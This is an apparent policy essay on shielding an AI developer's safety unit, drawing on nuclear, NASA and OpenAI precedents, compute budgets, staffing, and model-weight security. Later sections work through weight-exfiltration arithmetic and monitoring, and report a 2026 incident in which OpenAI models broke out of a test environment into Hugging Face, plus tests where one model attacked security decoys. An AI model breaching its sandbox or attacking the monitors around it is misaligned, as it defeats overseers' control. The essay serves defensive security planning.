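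The National Academies followed the NNSA's progress from 2016 to 2020 and found real improvement. Relations with the contractors had become less hostile, and most officials interviewed at the NNSA and the Department of Defense described the relationship between the two agencies as good. In 2016 the Secretary of Energy had issued a policy that made the managers in charge of the work responsible for weighing its risks, including safety and security. The Academies' panel heard nothing to suggest that the Energy Department was still taking this authority away from the NNSA. Some staff complained that the department's finance chief delayed or rejected requests to move money without a clear explanation, though other officials said this was the finance chief's job.

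All of this happened under the old statute, because Congress had not taken up the changes that the Augustine-Mies panel wanted. The same legal separation coincided with a bad working relationship in 2014 and a better one in 2020, so how people apply a charter must matter a great deal. Money may also have helped, since the NNSA's budget had grown and the White House had requested another 25% for fiscal 2021. The Academies' panel observed that tight or unstable budgets can worsen tensions between the NNSA and its partners. It called the progress "fragile" and found that people felt it mostly in upper management.

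During the government shutdown of October 2025, the NNSA furloughed about 1,400 people and kept 375. The Independent reported that this was the agency's first furlough in any shutdown. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the NNSA's federal workforce had fallen from 1,991 to 1,755 in little more than a year (Defense Daily, *GAO*, October 2026). Over the same period, the agency's workload reached its highest level since the Cold War. Setty (2026), in *GAO Finds Workforce Slump In Nuclear Weapons Agency*, reported that the decline included staff in mission-critical jobs. The workforce fell even though the law requires the Administrator to maintain "sufficient staff".

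The NNSA was still semi-autonomous in April 2026, according to Defense Daily's *White House Requests $32.8 billion For NNSA In Fiscal 2027 Topline*. In *Williams seeks to shake up NNSA’s ‘business as usual’*, Salem (2026) interviewed its current head, Brandon Williams, nearly a year into the job. One of his deputies, Matt Napoli, accepted the presidency of a university in November, as Defense Daily's *Napoli Departs NNSA To Lead Louisiana Tech* reported. The Academies had worried about vacancies like the one he will leave, and had proposed filling his post and two others without a Senate vote.

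### Fold it in, free it or repair it

Augustine and Mies wanted to end the NNSA's separate status and make it an office of the department. The Secretary would set policy and answer to the President and Congress for the nuclear mission. The head of the office would borrow lawyers, accountants and safety specialists from the department where practical, instead of employing a second set. This resembles the dual-hatting plan of 2000, except that the head of the office would choose, supervise and evaluate the borrowed staff, whereas the earlier plan would have left them under the department's control.

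The panel reasoned that a single set of support offices would end the duplication, and that a cabinet member could get the President's attention for nuclear weapons. The plan's weakness is that it depends on a good Secretary. Mike Rogers, who chaired the 2014 hearing, had asked for solutions that did not depend on particular people. Augustine answered that the country had to have Energy Secretaries who understood something about nuclear weapons and management. Mies admitted that the changes made by Ernest Moniz, then Secretary, might not last after he left office.

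Full independence was the other option the intelligence advisory board had offered in 1999. An agency outside the department would have no parent to duplicate its offices or overrule its managers. Mac Thornberry, who had chaired the House panel in 2000, told the 2014 hearing that Congress had taken the more conservative option instead of copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civil nuclear plants. But he wondered whether even an autonomous agency would do any better if it lacked the attention of the President and the Secretary of Defense. The Augustine-Mies panel and the National Academies rejected independence, and the Academies saw no clear benefit in it.

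Moving an agency out of its department protects it from the department, but somebody can still dismiss the people who run it, as has since happened at the NRC, Thornberry's example. Grist's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that in June 2025 President Trump fired NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson after Hanson had spoken about the importance of the agency's independence. No President had fired a commissioner before. That summer, Seth Cohen, a lawyer who had joined the Department of Energy, told a meeting, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do." More than 400 people have left the commission since Trump took office.

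The National Academies advised Congress not to change the legal relationship between the NNSA and the department, because they did not think the NNSA's place there caused the remaining problems. They wanted both organisations to enforce the roles they had already agreed on. They also recommended a fixed term for the Administrator, who would stay on until the Senate confirmed a successor. The Secretary and the Administrator at the time both told Congress that they wanted the NNSA to stay in the department, though neither was neutral.

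Repair has the best evidence, because the Department of Energy tried it and working relations with the NNSA improved. But the evidence comes largely from interviews, and the improvement depended on officials who wanted to cooperate. A developer setting up a new unit has an advantage over the NNSA, since it can decide which old approvals to abolish before anyone gets used to having both old and new ones.

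### Why two posts worked at Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors is the part of the NNSA responsible for the reactors that power US Navy ships. Augustine singled it out for "world-class performance" at the same hearing where he called the wider experiment a failure. Its director holds posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. Congress exempted this arrangement when it banned dual office holding in the rest of the agency.

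The arrangement rests on Executive Order 12344, which the Reagan Library (1982) reproduces. The order put one person in charge of the programme in both departments for an eight-year term. The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. Both Secretaries appoint the director with the President's approval, and both must agree to end the term early. Within the Department of Energy, the director reports to the Secretary through the Administrator but also has direct access to the Secretary. Title 32 kept the order in force "until changed by law", and Congress repeated that protection in December 2025 (U.S. Code, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, 2025).

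| | NNSA Administrator | Director of Naval Reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The President, with the Senate's consent | The Secretaries of Energy and the Navy, with the President's approval |
| Term | Three years for the first holder, none fixed as of 2020 | Eight years |
| Who must agree to early removal | The President, who needed a listed reason to remove the first holder | Both Secretaries |
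| Second post | Banned for NNSA staff elsewhere in the department, with exceptions | Required, in the Navy |

In the 2000 plan, the second post gave the parent control of the unit. The department's general counsel would have judged which of the department's legal instructions the NNSA could ignore. A general counsel who sided with the NNSA would have been arguing against their own office, and the Secretary could presumably have replaced them. At Naval Reactors, the second post joins two organisations working on the same reactors. Disputes between the Navy's and the department's engineers go to one person who is responsible for both groups and does not lose the job for displeasing one Secretary.

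The long term of office probably helps too, because a reactor director who expects to stay for eight years will still be there when some of today's shortcuts cause trouble, while the head of a government agency who leaves after two or three years may not be.

This does not prove that the order caused the good performance. Naval Reactors has a narrower job than the rest of the NNSA, and its customer badly wants safe reactors because sailors live next to them. An AI developer's customers do not bear all the harm if a model helps somebody else attack a hospital, so its sales department has less reason to agree with the unit. A company that copied only the eight-year term and the two posts would leave out the harder part of the arrangement, which is finding a second organisation that shares the unit's aim.

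### What a company can copy

An AI developer could easily adopt the NNSA's ban on orders from the parent's other departments. The hypothetical developer's charter could bar the finance, legal and security departments from directing any of the unit's 60 people, while letting the board send auditors to inspect the unit's work. It could also bar unit staff from holding a second job elsewhere in the company. Staff should also receive their salaries, bonuses and promotions from the unit.

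An exception might make sense when the unit has to borrow a specialist, such as a lawyer who knows export law. The Augustine-Mies plan suggests the condition that the head of the unit choose the specialist and evaluate the work. The borrowed lawyer should not be the company's general counsel, because the unit may need advice on refusing something the general counsel has approved.

The developer should also decide which existing approvals the unit's decision replaces. Otherwise a launch that already needs consent from the legal, security and safety teams will need a fourth, and managers will learn to treat all four as obstacles. Routine decisions should stay with the head of the unit. The National Academies found that disagreements in the NNSA's programme for making plutonium pits, a component of nuclear weapons, kept rising to senior officials because the programme's manager lacked final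 authority over technical matters. Sending such disagreements to a board committee that meets every few weeks would be even worse.

Enforcement is much harder for a developer to copy, because neither the Department of Energy nor the NNSA could change the NNSA's charter without Congress. When Richardson wanted to delegate his authority over the NNSA to his own staff, he had to ask members of Congress to change the law, and the restriction still stands. When he gave his officials second posts, the House panel could publish its objections, and Congress could ban the practice. Congress changed the charter often. The Department of Energy's *National Nuclear Security Administration Act* (2020) lists at least seven laws that amended it between 2000 and 2006.

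A chief executive in Richardson's position would ask the board. The chief executive may sit on the board and may have helped choose its members. Unless the company has bound itself, the directors can privately rewrite the charter in an afternoon, including any promise that the head will serve for eight years.

The company can slow down attempts to weaken the unit by delaying any charter amendment that loosens its control, for example by 90 days, while letting amendments that tighten it take effect at once. A chief executive who wants to release a blocked model next week then gains nothing by rewriting the charter. The delay must also apply to amendments to the delay itself, or the board could abolish it first. The drawback is that a mistaken rule could hold up a harmless product for three months.

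Publishing the charter and every change to it would add some pressure on the company. If the head left early, the company could also publish the reasons, with a statement from the head. Employees who disagreed could then cite the charter, as the House panel cited Title 32. Publicity has less force than law, though, and a board under enough commercial pressure may accept a short period of bad press.

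The closest substitute for Congress is an outside party whose consent the board needs. A developer could sign a contract with a lender, an insurer or a government customer that requires the other party's consent before the developer removes the unit's head or weakens its charter. Removal would then need the consent of two separate organisations, as it does at Naval Reactors. This is a proposal, and how well it works would depend heavily on who the outside party is. A lender may care mainly about revenue, and a government may want the dangerous capability for itself. The US government was among the first testers of GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capability.

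Outside consent would also make a bad head harder to remove, so Spratt's objection applies here too. A unit can be wrong about a model, and a strong charter protects its bad decisions as well as its good ones. The company can reduce this danger by borrowing the NNSA's exception for technical findings. Any tester in the unit could send results directly to the board committee without the head's permission, including results that contradict the head's decision. The committee would need at least one member who could understand the results.

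## Budget, computing power and staff

An executive who cannot overrule the unit can still weaken it by denying it resources. The head of the unit at the invented developer might have the authority to refuse a launch but no machines free to test the model before the launch date. The unit would then have to either approve a model it had barely examined or block it without evidence. A few such refusals would give the chief executive a fair argument for closing the unit.

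### What protects a budget

A protected budget needs a minimum that the parent organization cannot cut. If the head of research sets that minimum, the unit depends on someone whose models it judges. A board committee is a better choice because it does not need the computing power itself. A separate budget line is not enough if the parent still controls the amount, as the Secretary of Energy did with the NNSA's budget.

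The unit's budget period should be longer than the time it takes to develop a model. A unit with a one-year budget may have to ask the parent company for next year's money while it is ruling on that company's most profitable product. The charter also has to allow for financial difficulty, since no company can promise to spend money it does not have. A reasonable rule would let the parent cut the unit's budget only in proportion to cuts in the parent's own research spending, and only with written reasons. The unit should keep any money it has not spent, because otherwise the personnel department could cut its budget by delaying new hires.

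Money is the easiest resource for an AI developer to promise the unit, but it may be the least useful. An ordinary department that runs short of computing power can rent more from a cloud company, but the unit cannot do this for an unreleased model without taking the weights outside its own security perimeter. The hypothetical trillion-parameter model needs about a terabyte of chip memory just to load, and testing the worst it can do requires further training and many attempts at each task. The research department wants the same chips for the next model and the product department wants them for customers, so whoever decides which jobs run first also decides whether the unit gets its results before the launch.

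### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise to set aside computing power for safety. In July 2023 it announced its Superalignment team, which was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead it. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The company called the team its main bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute.

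Ten months later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that its computing power came from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. One source said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%.

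These sources were anonymous, but Leike said much the same in public when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They described relying more on rigorous testing of models in development than on theories about future ones.

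Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Another said the team had been short from the start. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. A budget floor should make that kind of influence unnecessary. After both leaders resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 people. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold it into broader research efforts.

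That summer, five senators asked Altman in a letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, what share of its computing power OpenAI was giving to safety research, if not 20%. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), the company replied that it would continue to uphold its 20% commitment over multiple years. In a post reproduced by NDTV (2024), Altman described the commitment as at least 20% of computing power for safety efforts "across the entire company".

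Both accounts could be true, because Kahn's sources were describing what one team received and Altman was describing a total for the company. The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI, which said in it that it expected other teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence and described work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as additional, while Altman's description is broad enough to include that work. The four years also run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still say that most of the computing power is yet to come, and the team had no figure to show that the company had broken its promise.

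### What 20% can amount to

The words "secured to date" limited the promise to a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, and a developer's fleet of chips can grow very quickly. One of Kahn's sources said the team did not know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last. Suppose that a fleet provides 100 units of computing power in the first year and triples every year, a rate chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The table compares the three readings, all based on the first year's fleet, with 20% of each year's fleet.

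| What the unit receives | Year 1 (fleet of 100) | Year 2 (300) | Year 3 (900) | Year 4 (2,700) | Share of all four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 unit a year, then 17 in the last | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% of the current fleet | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

On the most generous reading that treats the allocation as a fixed amount, the ring-fenced unit still has 20 units of computing power after three years, but that is 0.7% of the fleet's 2,700. It receives 80 units over the whole period, while a constant percentage of the fleet would have given it 800. On the other two fixed-amount readings, it receives only 20 in total.

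A fixed quantity of computing power keeps some value, because 20 units of it will run the same experiment in the fourth year as in the first. But by then the company will probably have used its larger fleet to train larger models, which take more computing power to test. The ring-fenced unit would have to choose between studying old models thoroughly and studying new ones superficially.

### Quantity, share or place in the queue

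A fixed quantity of computing power is the easiest promise to check. If the charter gives the unit 2,000 chips of a named type, the staff can count them. The parent could still deliver the chips late or with slow connections between them, so the unit should run the same test job every month and record how long it takes. The parent's simplest evasion is to leave the unit's allocation unchanged while the rest of the fleet grows, which shrinks the unit's share. The unit would notice this only if it also knew the size of the fleet.

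An allocation set as a percentage of the parent's computing power grows as the parent adds machines, but people can disagree about what counts. The parent can shrink the total by leaving out rented machines or those that serve customers. It can also inflate the safety share by counting work it would have done anyway, such as tuning a product's filters. The unit cannot detect either from its own machines, so it needs access to the whole company's records or an auditor who has that access.

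A disclosure by Anthropic shows how much these definitions matter. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures for the industry, including the allocation of computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety took about 6% of the company's research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, while AI-led research took about 12%. If, hypothetically, research and development used half of Anthropic's total compute, safety's share of the total would be 3%. The estimate is the company's own, covers one week and does not commit Anthropic to a minimum share. But Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, and a unit guaranteed a minimum percentage would need similar monitoring.

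The charter could instead guarantee the unit's jobs priority in the computing queue. This suits testing before a launch, when the unit needs a lot of computing power for a few weeks and much less afterwards. The parent could evade the guarantee by reserving most machines outside the queue, declaring its own jobs emergencies, or interrupting the unit's jobs after they start. The unit would notice within days, because the scheduling software records when each job was submitted, started and stopped. But priority doesn't guarantee the unit a total amount of computing power, and without a limit on its use, the unit could hold up the whole company with badly planned experiments.

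For the invented developer, a combination would work better than any of these alone. The unit could own enough chips to store and run its most dangerous model versions, receive a percentage of the developer's computing power for longer research, and get priority, up to a cap, when a new model arrives for testing. It could lend idle chips to the research department, provided it gets them back within a day. Launches should also wait for the tests. The product department will then want the unit to have enough machines, because a shortage would delay the launch.

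### NASA and the question of who pays

NASA had trouble for decades with safety staff being funded by the programmes they checked. In the early 1960s, the human space flight programme funded the agency's Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance. The office had disappeared from the organisation charts by 1963, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. In 1990, Congress's auditors published a report titled "Funding for NASA's Safety Organizations Should Be Centralized".

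In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had struck it during launch, and managers had concluded it was no threat, despite their engineers' concerns. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the shuttle's safety organisations still depended largely on the shuttle programme for funding, which "hampers their status as independent advisors". It also found that this dependence limited their ability to pass warnings to the rest of NASA.

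The board called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority to set the technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Only the authority could grant a waiver, which is permission to depart from a standard. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs. Warwick quotes board member Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board wanted NASA to prepare a detailed plan for the authority before the shuttle flew again, and to send annual reports to Congress.

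After the accident, NASA created an Engineering and Safety Center at its Langley site in Virginia. In a statement carried by SpaceNews, the agency said the centre would coordinate and carry out safety assessments for every programme. NASA later described it as providing independent testing, analysis and review, with specialists from across the country. This gave programme managers a second opinion from outside their own staff. However, the board had asked for a stronger power, the power to refuse waivers. A manager can carry on despite a worrying assessment, but not without a waiver that the authority has refused to grant. An AI developer should likewise decide whether it is funding a unit that can only assess work or one that can stop it.

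Separate funding would not have been enough to save Columbia. Foam from the same part of the fuel tank had come off on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. Engineers had decided after the first case that the shuttle could tolerate the damage, and each safe return made the next strike look more normal. People with their own budget can make the same mistake. The board criticised NASA for keeping system safety engineering apart from mainstream engineering, which left it with too little influence on the shuttle's design. It wanted safety engineers to be funded separately from the programme but still to share their knowledge with it.

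At an AI developer, the equivalent of headquarters funding is an allocation by the board of directors. But the unit's chips come from a fleet shared with the rest of the company, so another department has to give them up. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled the choice between taking them from customers and taking them from research on more capable models. Taking them from customers leaves the research timetable unchanged. Taking them from research gives safety work more time before each new capability arrives, but the company is exposed to the risks at each level for longer, and customers wait longer for better models. It is better to take the chips from customers alone if they would gain a great deal from the finished research, and from both if they would gain less.

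In Gan's main calculation, moving computing power from customers to safety, more heavily at the start, reduced the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%. With a starting probability of 25%, it fell to 14%. The starting figures are assumptions, so these are not forecasts. The more useful result for a charter is that committing to a fixed percentage before anyone knew how well safety research would work had little downside in the model, unless that research also made AI more capable. This exception may matter a good deal in practice, since research on making a model follow instructions can also make it a better product. The AI Futures Project, which Gan cites, has proposed minimum shares for both customers and transparent safety research. With both minimums in place, any shortage would reduce research on more capable models.

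### Pay, careers and isolation

Computing power is of little use without skilled staff. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test the strongest models before release. Diena.lt's *„OpenAI“, „Anthropic“ ir „Google“ nori sukurti DI standartų instituciją* reports that he wanted it to have substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to attract world-class technical staff and pay for large-scale tests.

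Few outsiders know how many people developers assign to safety. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported an estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, of 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000. Glass.ai worked from LinkedIn profiles and other public sources, so it probably missed some people. The first three companies called the estimate too low but declined to give their own numbers. Anthropic replied that safety was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function". That may be a good way to work, but it makes a minimum number of safety staff almost impossible to enforce, because managers can argue about who counts. Anyone can check whether the invented unit still has its 60 people, because they are on its own payroll.

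A staff floor should count filled posts, because a hiring freeze can empty a unit without touching its budget. It should also specify a number, since the law requires "sufficient staff" at the NNSA and the workforce there shrank anyway. In a unit of 60, a few vacancies make a large difference. Keeping two people on watch at all hours takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time staff, not counting cover for holidays and illness.

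Pay can compromise staff who have every other protection. Employees of AI companies often receive part of their pay in shares, so testers who block a profitable launch may make themselves poorer. Shares can also discourage staff from criticising the company. Kahn reported that OpenAI's leaving agreements let the company take back vested shares, which employees had already earned, from anyone who criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about the clause and that OpenAI had never used it, and the company later promised not to enforce such agreements except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. A charter could rule out these clauses for the unit's staff from the start. Replacing shares with cash would remove more of the conflict, but the company would have to offer a lot of cash to attract good researchers who expect its value to double.

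Careers are harder to protect than pay. Staff who expect to return to the research department have a reason not to annoy the people who run it. But ambitious researchers may not join the unit if they can never go back. One compromise would let staff return with their seniority intact, but not straight to a group whose model they had recently judged. The unit also needs senior technical posts, so that staff can be promoted without leaving or becoming managers.

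Researchers may also worry about losing touch with their field, because they cannot publish much of what they find and have fewer colleagues to argue with. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, noted that OpenAI had moved the Superalignment researchers into its main research arm rather than keep them "cloistered", though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would put safety first. Separation does not explain all the departures from OpenAI, however. Leike complained about priorities and computing power, and Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who left around the time he and Sutskever did, including the cofounder John Schulman.

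The unit's one strong attraction is that its staff can study models nobody else may access, but they need enough computing power to do so. The board committee should therefore ask each year how many candidates turned down the unit for a job elsewhere in the company, and why, because those who have seen the research department's machines will know if the unit's are worse.

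## The security perimeter

A unit with enough chips and staff still has to control what enters and leaves. Its security perimeter should stop people from taking a dangerous model out and stop the model from getting out by itself. Companies have long experience with thieves and careless employees, but much less with software that looks for gaps in the network while it works on a task.

### RAND's five security levels

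How strong a perimeter has to be depends on who is trying to get through it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed more than 30 security and AI specialists and described five levels of security for model weights. Each level is defined by the attackers it should usually defeat and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of a measure added at this level |
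|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A login that needs more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own staff | A cap on how many people can reach the weights |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed hackers | A limit on outgoing data built into the hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network |

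Ring-fencing a unit from the rest of the company only makes sense from SL3 upwards, because RAND excluded insider threats from SL2, although it called them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

The measures are RAND's estimate of the minimum and were not intended as a test that a company could pass. The specialists mostly agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed deeply about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

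RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers, by 2028 or 2029, to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The requirements are meant to stop a state operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft starts with what takes longest, such as buildings and chips. Security officers from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

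Outsiders cannot easily tell where any developer stands on this scale. OpenAI published three posts about the security of its Astra model in August and September 2026, and none gives a RAND level. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, said weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops. A developer that allowed this would fail SL2, though the speaker expected the practice to fade. The task force's target date suggests that its members think SL5 is some way off.

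A company's self-assigned security level would be weak evidence that it is secure, because a thief needs only one way in. RAND counted 38 kinds of attack, and strong encryption does little to stop a bribed engineer.

### Who gets in

Staff must be vetted before they enter the unit, and Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades. The lowest grade gets baseline checks. For the two highest, the employer interviews candidates and their references and verifies what they say. People in the top grade, called custodians, also accept closer monitoring and restrictions after they leave. Only custodians may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. The invented unit would need more than three or four custodians to keep two people on watch at all hours.

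The draft describes this vetting as the closest a private company can get to a government security clearance, and leaves open whether it is close enough. A company cannot check a candidate against intelligence files. Vetting also covers mainly the person's past, and the debt or grievance that leads to a leak may come later.

For this reason the draft includes an insider threat programme, which combines computer monitoring with personnel records. The draft reproduces guidance from the US standards body NIST that a pattern of disgruntled behaviour and conflict with colleagues precedes some insider crimes. But the unit's staff are supposed to raise objections, and a tester who keeps arguing that a model is too dangerous to launch could look, in the personnel file, much like an employee about to steal it. The unit's charter should therefore require someone to tell the board committee whenever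 a tester loses access, and why.

The access list, drawn up after vetting, should name each person and state what that person may do. At SL3, RAND would make all access temporary. Up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights, with a limit on the output. Up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and only 20 could copy them.

A list of names also lets a company answer questions quickly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. The order concerned customers, but a unit with 60 people on its list could comply with a similar order about staff in a few minutes.

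The main reason to keep the list short is that every name on it adds some risk. Suppose that each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking something in a given year, and that these chances are independent. The figure is an assumption. With n people and a yearly chance of p for each:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the unit's 60 people this comes to 5.8%. For all 3,000 employees of the invented developer it comes to 95%.

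The comparison makes the unit look safer than it is in several ways. It assumes that the other 2,940 employees lose their access completely, which is false if an old copy remains on a research server. It covers only one year, and over five years the unit's 5.8% grows to 26%. It treats everyone as equally risky, although an engineer who can copy the weights could do far more damage than a tester who can only query the model. It also treats each person's chance as independent, although one convincing fake email or round of redundancies can affect many people at once.

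Moving the weights into the unit would probably also change p. A foreign intelligence service that wanted the weights would no longer have to work out which of 3,000 people to approach. If this raised each person's yearly chance to 1%, the unit's figure would be 45%. That is still better than 95%, but a much smaller improvement than the first calculation implied.

RAND's specialists disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND suggested that better software could ease the dispute, because many people who now have full access to the weights only need to send the model inputs and read its outputs.

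### Approval by two people

Certain actions should need two people, even when both are on the list. At SL3, RAND requires two approvals for changes to sensitive code, with no emergency command that skips the second. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each full copy of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose that a custodian take part in every operation on the weights. They suggest splitting a cryptographic key between two people so that neither half works alone.

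Under the earlier assumption, the chance that at least one of the unit's 60 people would leak in a given year is 5.8%, while the chance that at least two would leak in the same year is about 0.17%. If all 3,000 employees could approve each other's requests, the chance of at least two leaking in the same year would be 80%. Two-person approval is therefore much more useful when few people can give it.

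The real risk could be lower than 0.17%, because two people willing to leak may never discover each other. It could also be much higher, because a thief doesn't need a willing accomplice if a busy colleague approves requests without reading them. NIST's guidance suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. Rotation may also reduce carelessness, since two people who always work together tend to stop checking each other.

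### Machines, networks and outgoing data

The unit's machines need to be separate from the company's. The draft standard describes a protected network with no connection to any outside network. It contains "weight enclaves", groups of machines that can reach the weights, each in a single building. Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. Research experiments carried out by AI models run elsewhere on the protected network. The rooms have interlocking doors, no wireless devices, and no windows unless a safety code requires them.

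Isolation suits an unreleased model better than one on sale, which customers have to reach over the internet. Even at SL5, RAND exempts weights in production use from complete isolation, and calls for research into devices that would protect them better. Disconnected networks are not perfectly safe either, since RAND lists ways to break into them.

Some information has to come out, or the unit would be useless. But a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, so a hardware limit on outgoing data can let the answers through while making it very slow to copy the model. Take the invented developer's one terabyte of weights and a limit of one megabyte a second:

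1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

A thief would have to go unnoticed for all of that time. The limit could also be lower, because one megabyte is about the text of a long novel, and 60 people do not need that much text every second. At 10 kilobytes a second, the same copy would take more than three years.

However, a thief does not need the whole terabyte. The invented model uses eight bits for each parameter, and RAND notes that models stored at four bits still perform decently, which halves the file. Many models also divide part of their network into specialised sections called experts, and RAND warns that stealing perhaps a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the weights at four bits each is 125 gigabytes, which would take about 35 hours to transfer at one megabyte a second. RAND advises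 companies to assume that the useful size of a model is at most a tenth of the file size, because people will probably find more shortcuts.

The limit should also apply to everyone's combined output. RAND suggests holding the total to less than 1% of the weights a year, or 10 gigabytes for the invented model. It also suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte per researcher and a maximum of about 50 accounts. Fifty full quotas would total 600 gigabytes a year, so the two suggestions conflict for a model this small. Someone who gained control of all 50 accounts could take the 125 gigabytes in about ten weeks.

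The specialists RAND consulted had a "heated debate" about limits of this kind. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly hamper legitimate work. Both views could be right, for different jobs. A tester who needs a few pages of results would hardly notice a limit, but one who wants detailed records of the model's internal activity would run into it every day. The draft standard moves the second kind of work inside the enclave, so that only the conclusions have to come out.

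Long copying times do not protect secrets that are smaller than a model. The virology module described earlier would take up 60 gigabytes and could be copied out in under 17 hours, and a thief who already had the rest of the model would need nothing more. A written answer about how to build a virus could be copied out in a fraction of a second. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some research methods can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so they may not need to cross the network at all. To protect these, the unit has to rely on its controls over people.

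### Logs and response

Logs record who accessed a model, when, and what came out. RAND expects a company to log every sensitive action from SL2 upward. At SL3, staff review a sample of the logs while software checks for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in outgoing data. The company also sets out decoys, which could be fake weight files that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. SL4 adds hardware protection so that an intruder who controls a machine cannot erase the logs. The unit should also make sure that switching off a safeguard does not switch off its log, which happened with the biology filters for Anthropic's contractors.

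A log is of little use unless someone acts on it in time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that monitor a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something. If a critical boundary seems to be at risk, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

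Deadlines and data limits work well together. If the whole procedure took an hour, a thief limited to one megabyte a second would get 3.6 gigabytes, or 0.36% of the hypothetical model's weights. But an hour is a long time when a model has got onto somebody else's network. In a unit, the person on watch should be able to stop a job immediately and explain afterwards. Otherwise, two teams with different interests may spend the half hour arguing.

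### The failures of 2026

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models obtained credentials and found a previously unknown flaw. The two researchers reject the common description of the models as having "gone rogue", because it draws attention away from the people who reduced the safeguards and isolated the environment badly. In the researchers' account, the models followed instructions to find complicated paths through a computer system, and nobody had reliably enforced any boundary.

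They are right about who was responsible, but models also differ in how likely they are to attack the security systems around them. After the incident, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and placed decoys in those systems to see whether the models would attack them instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Better training can therefore make such attacks less frequent. Relying on training alone would be rash, since OpenAI ran the tests itself and a model may meet situations that they did not cover.

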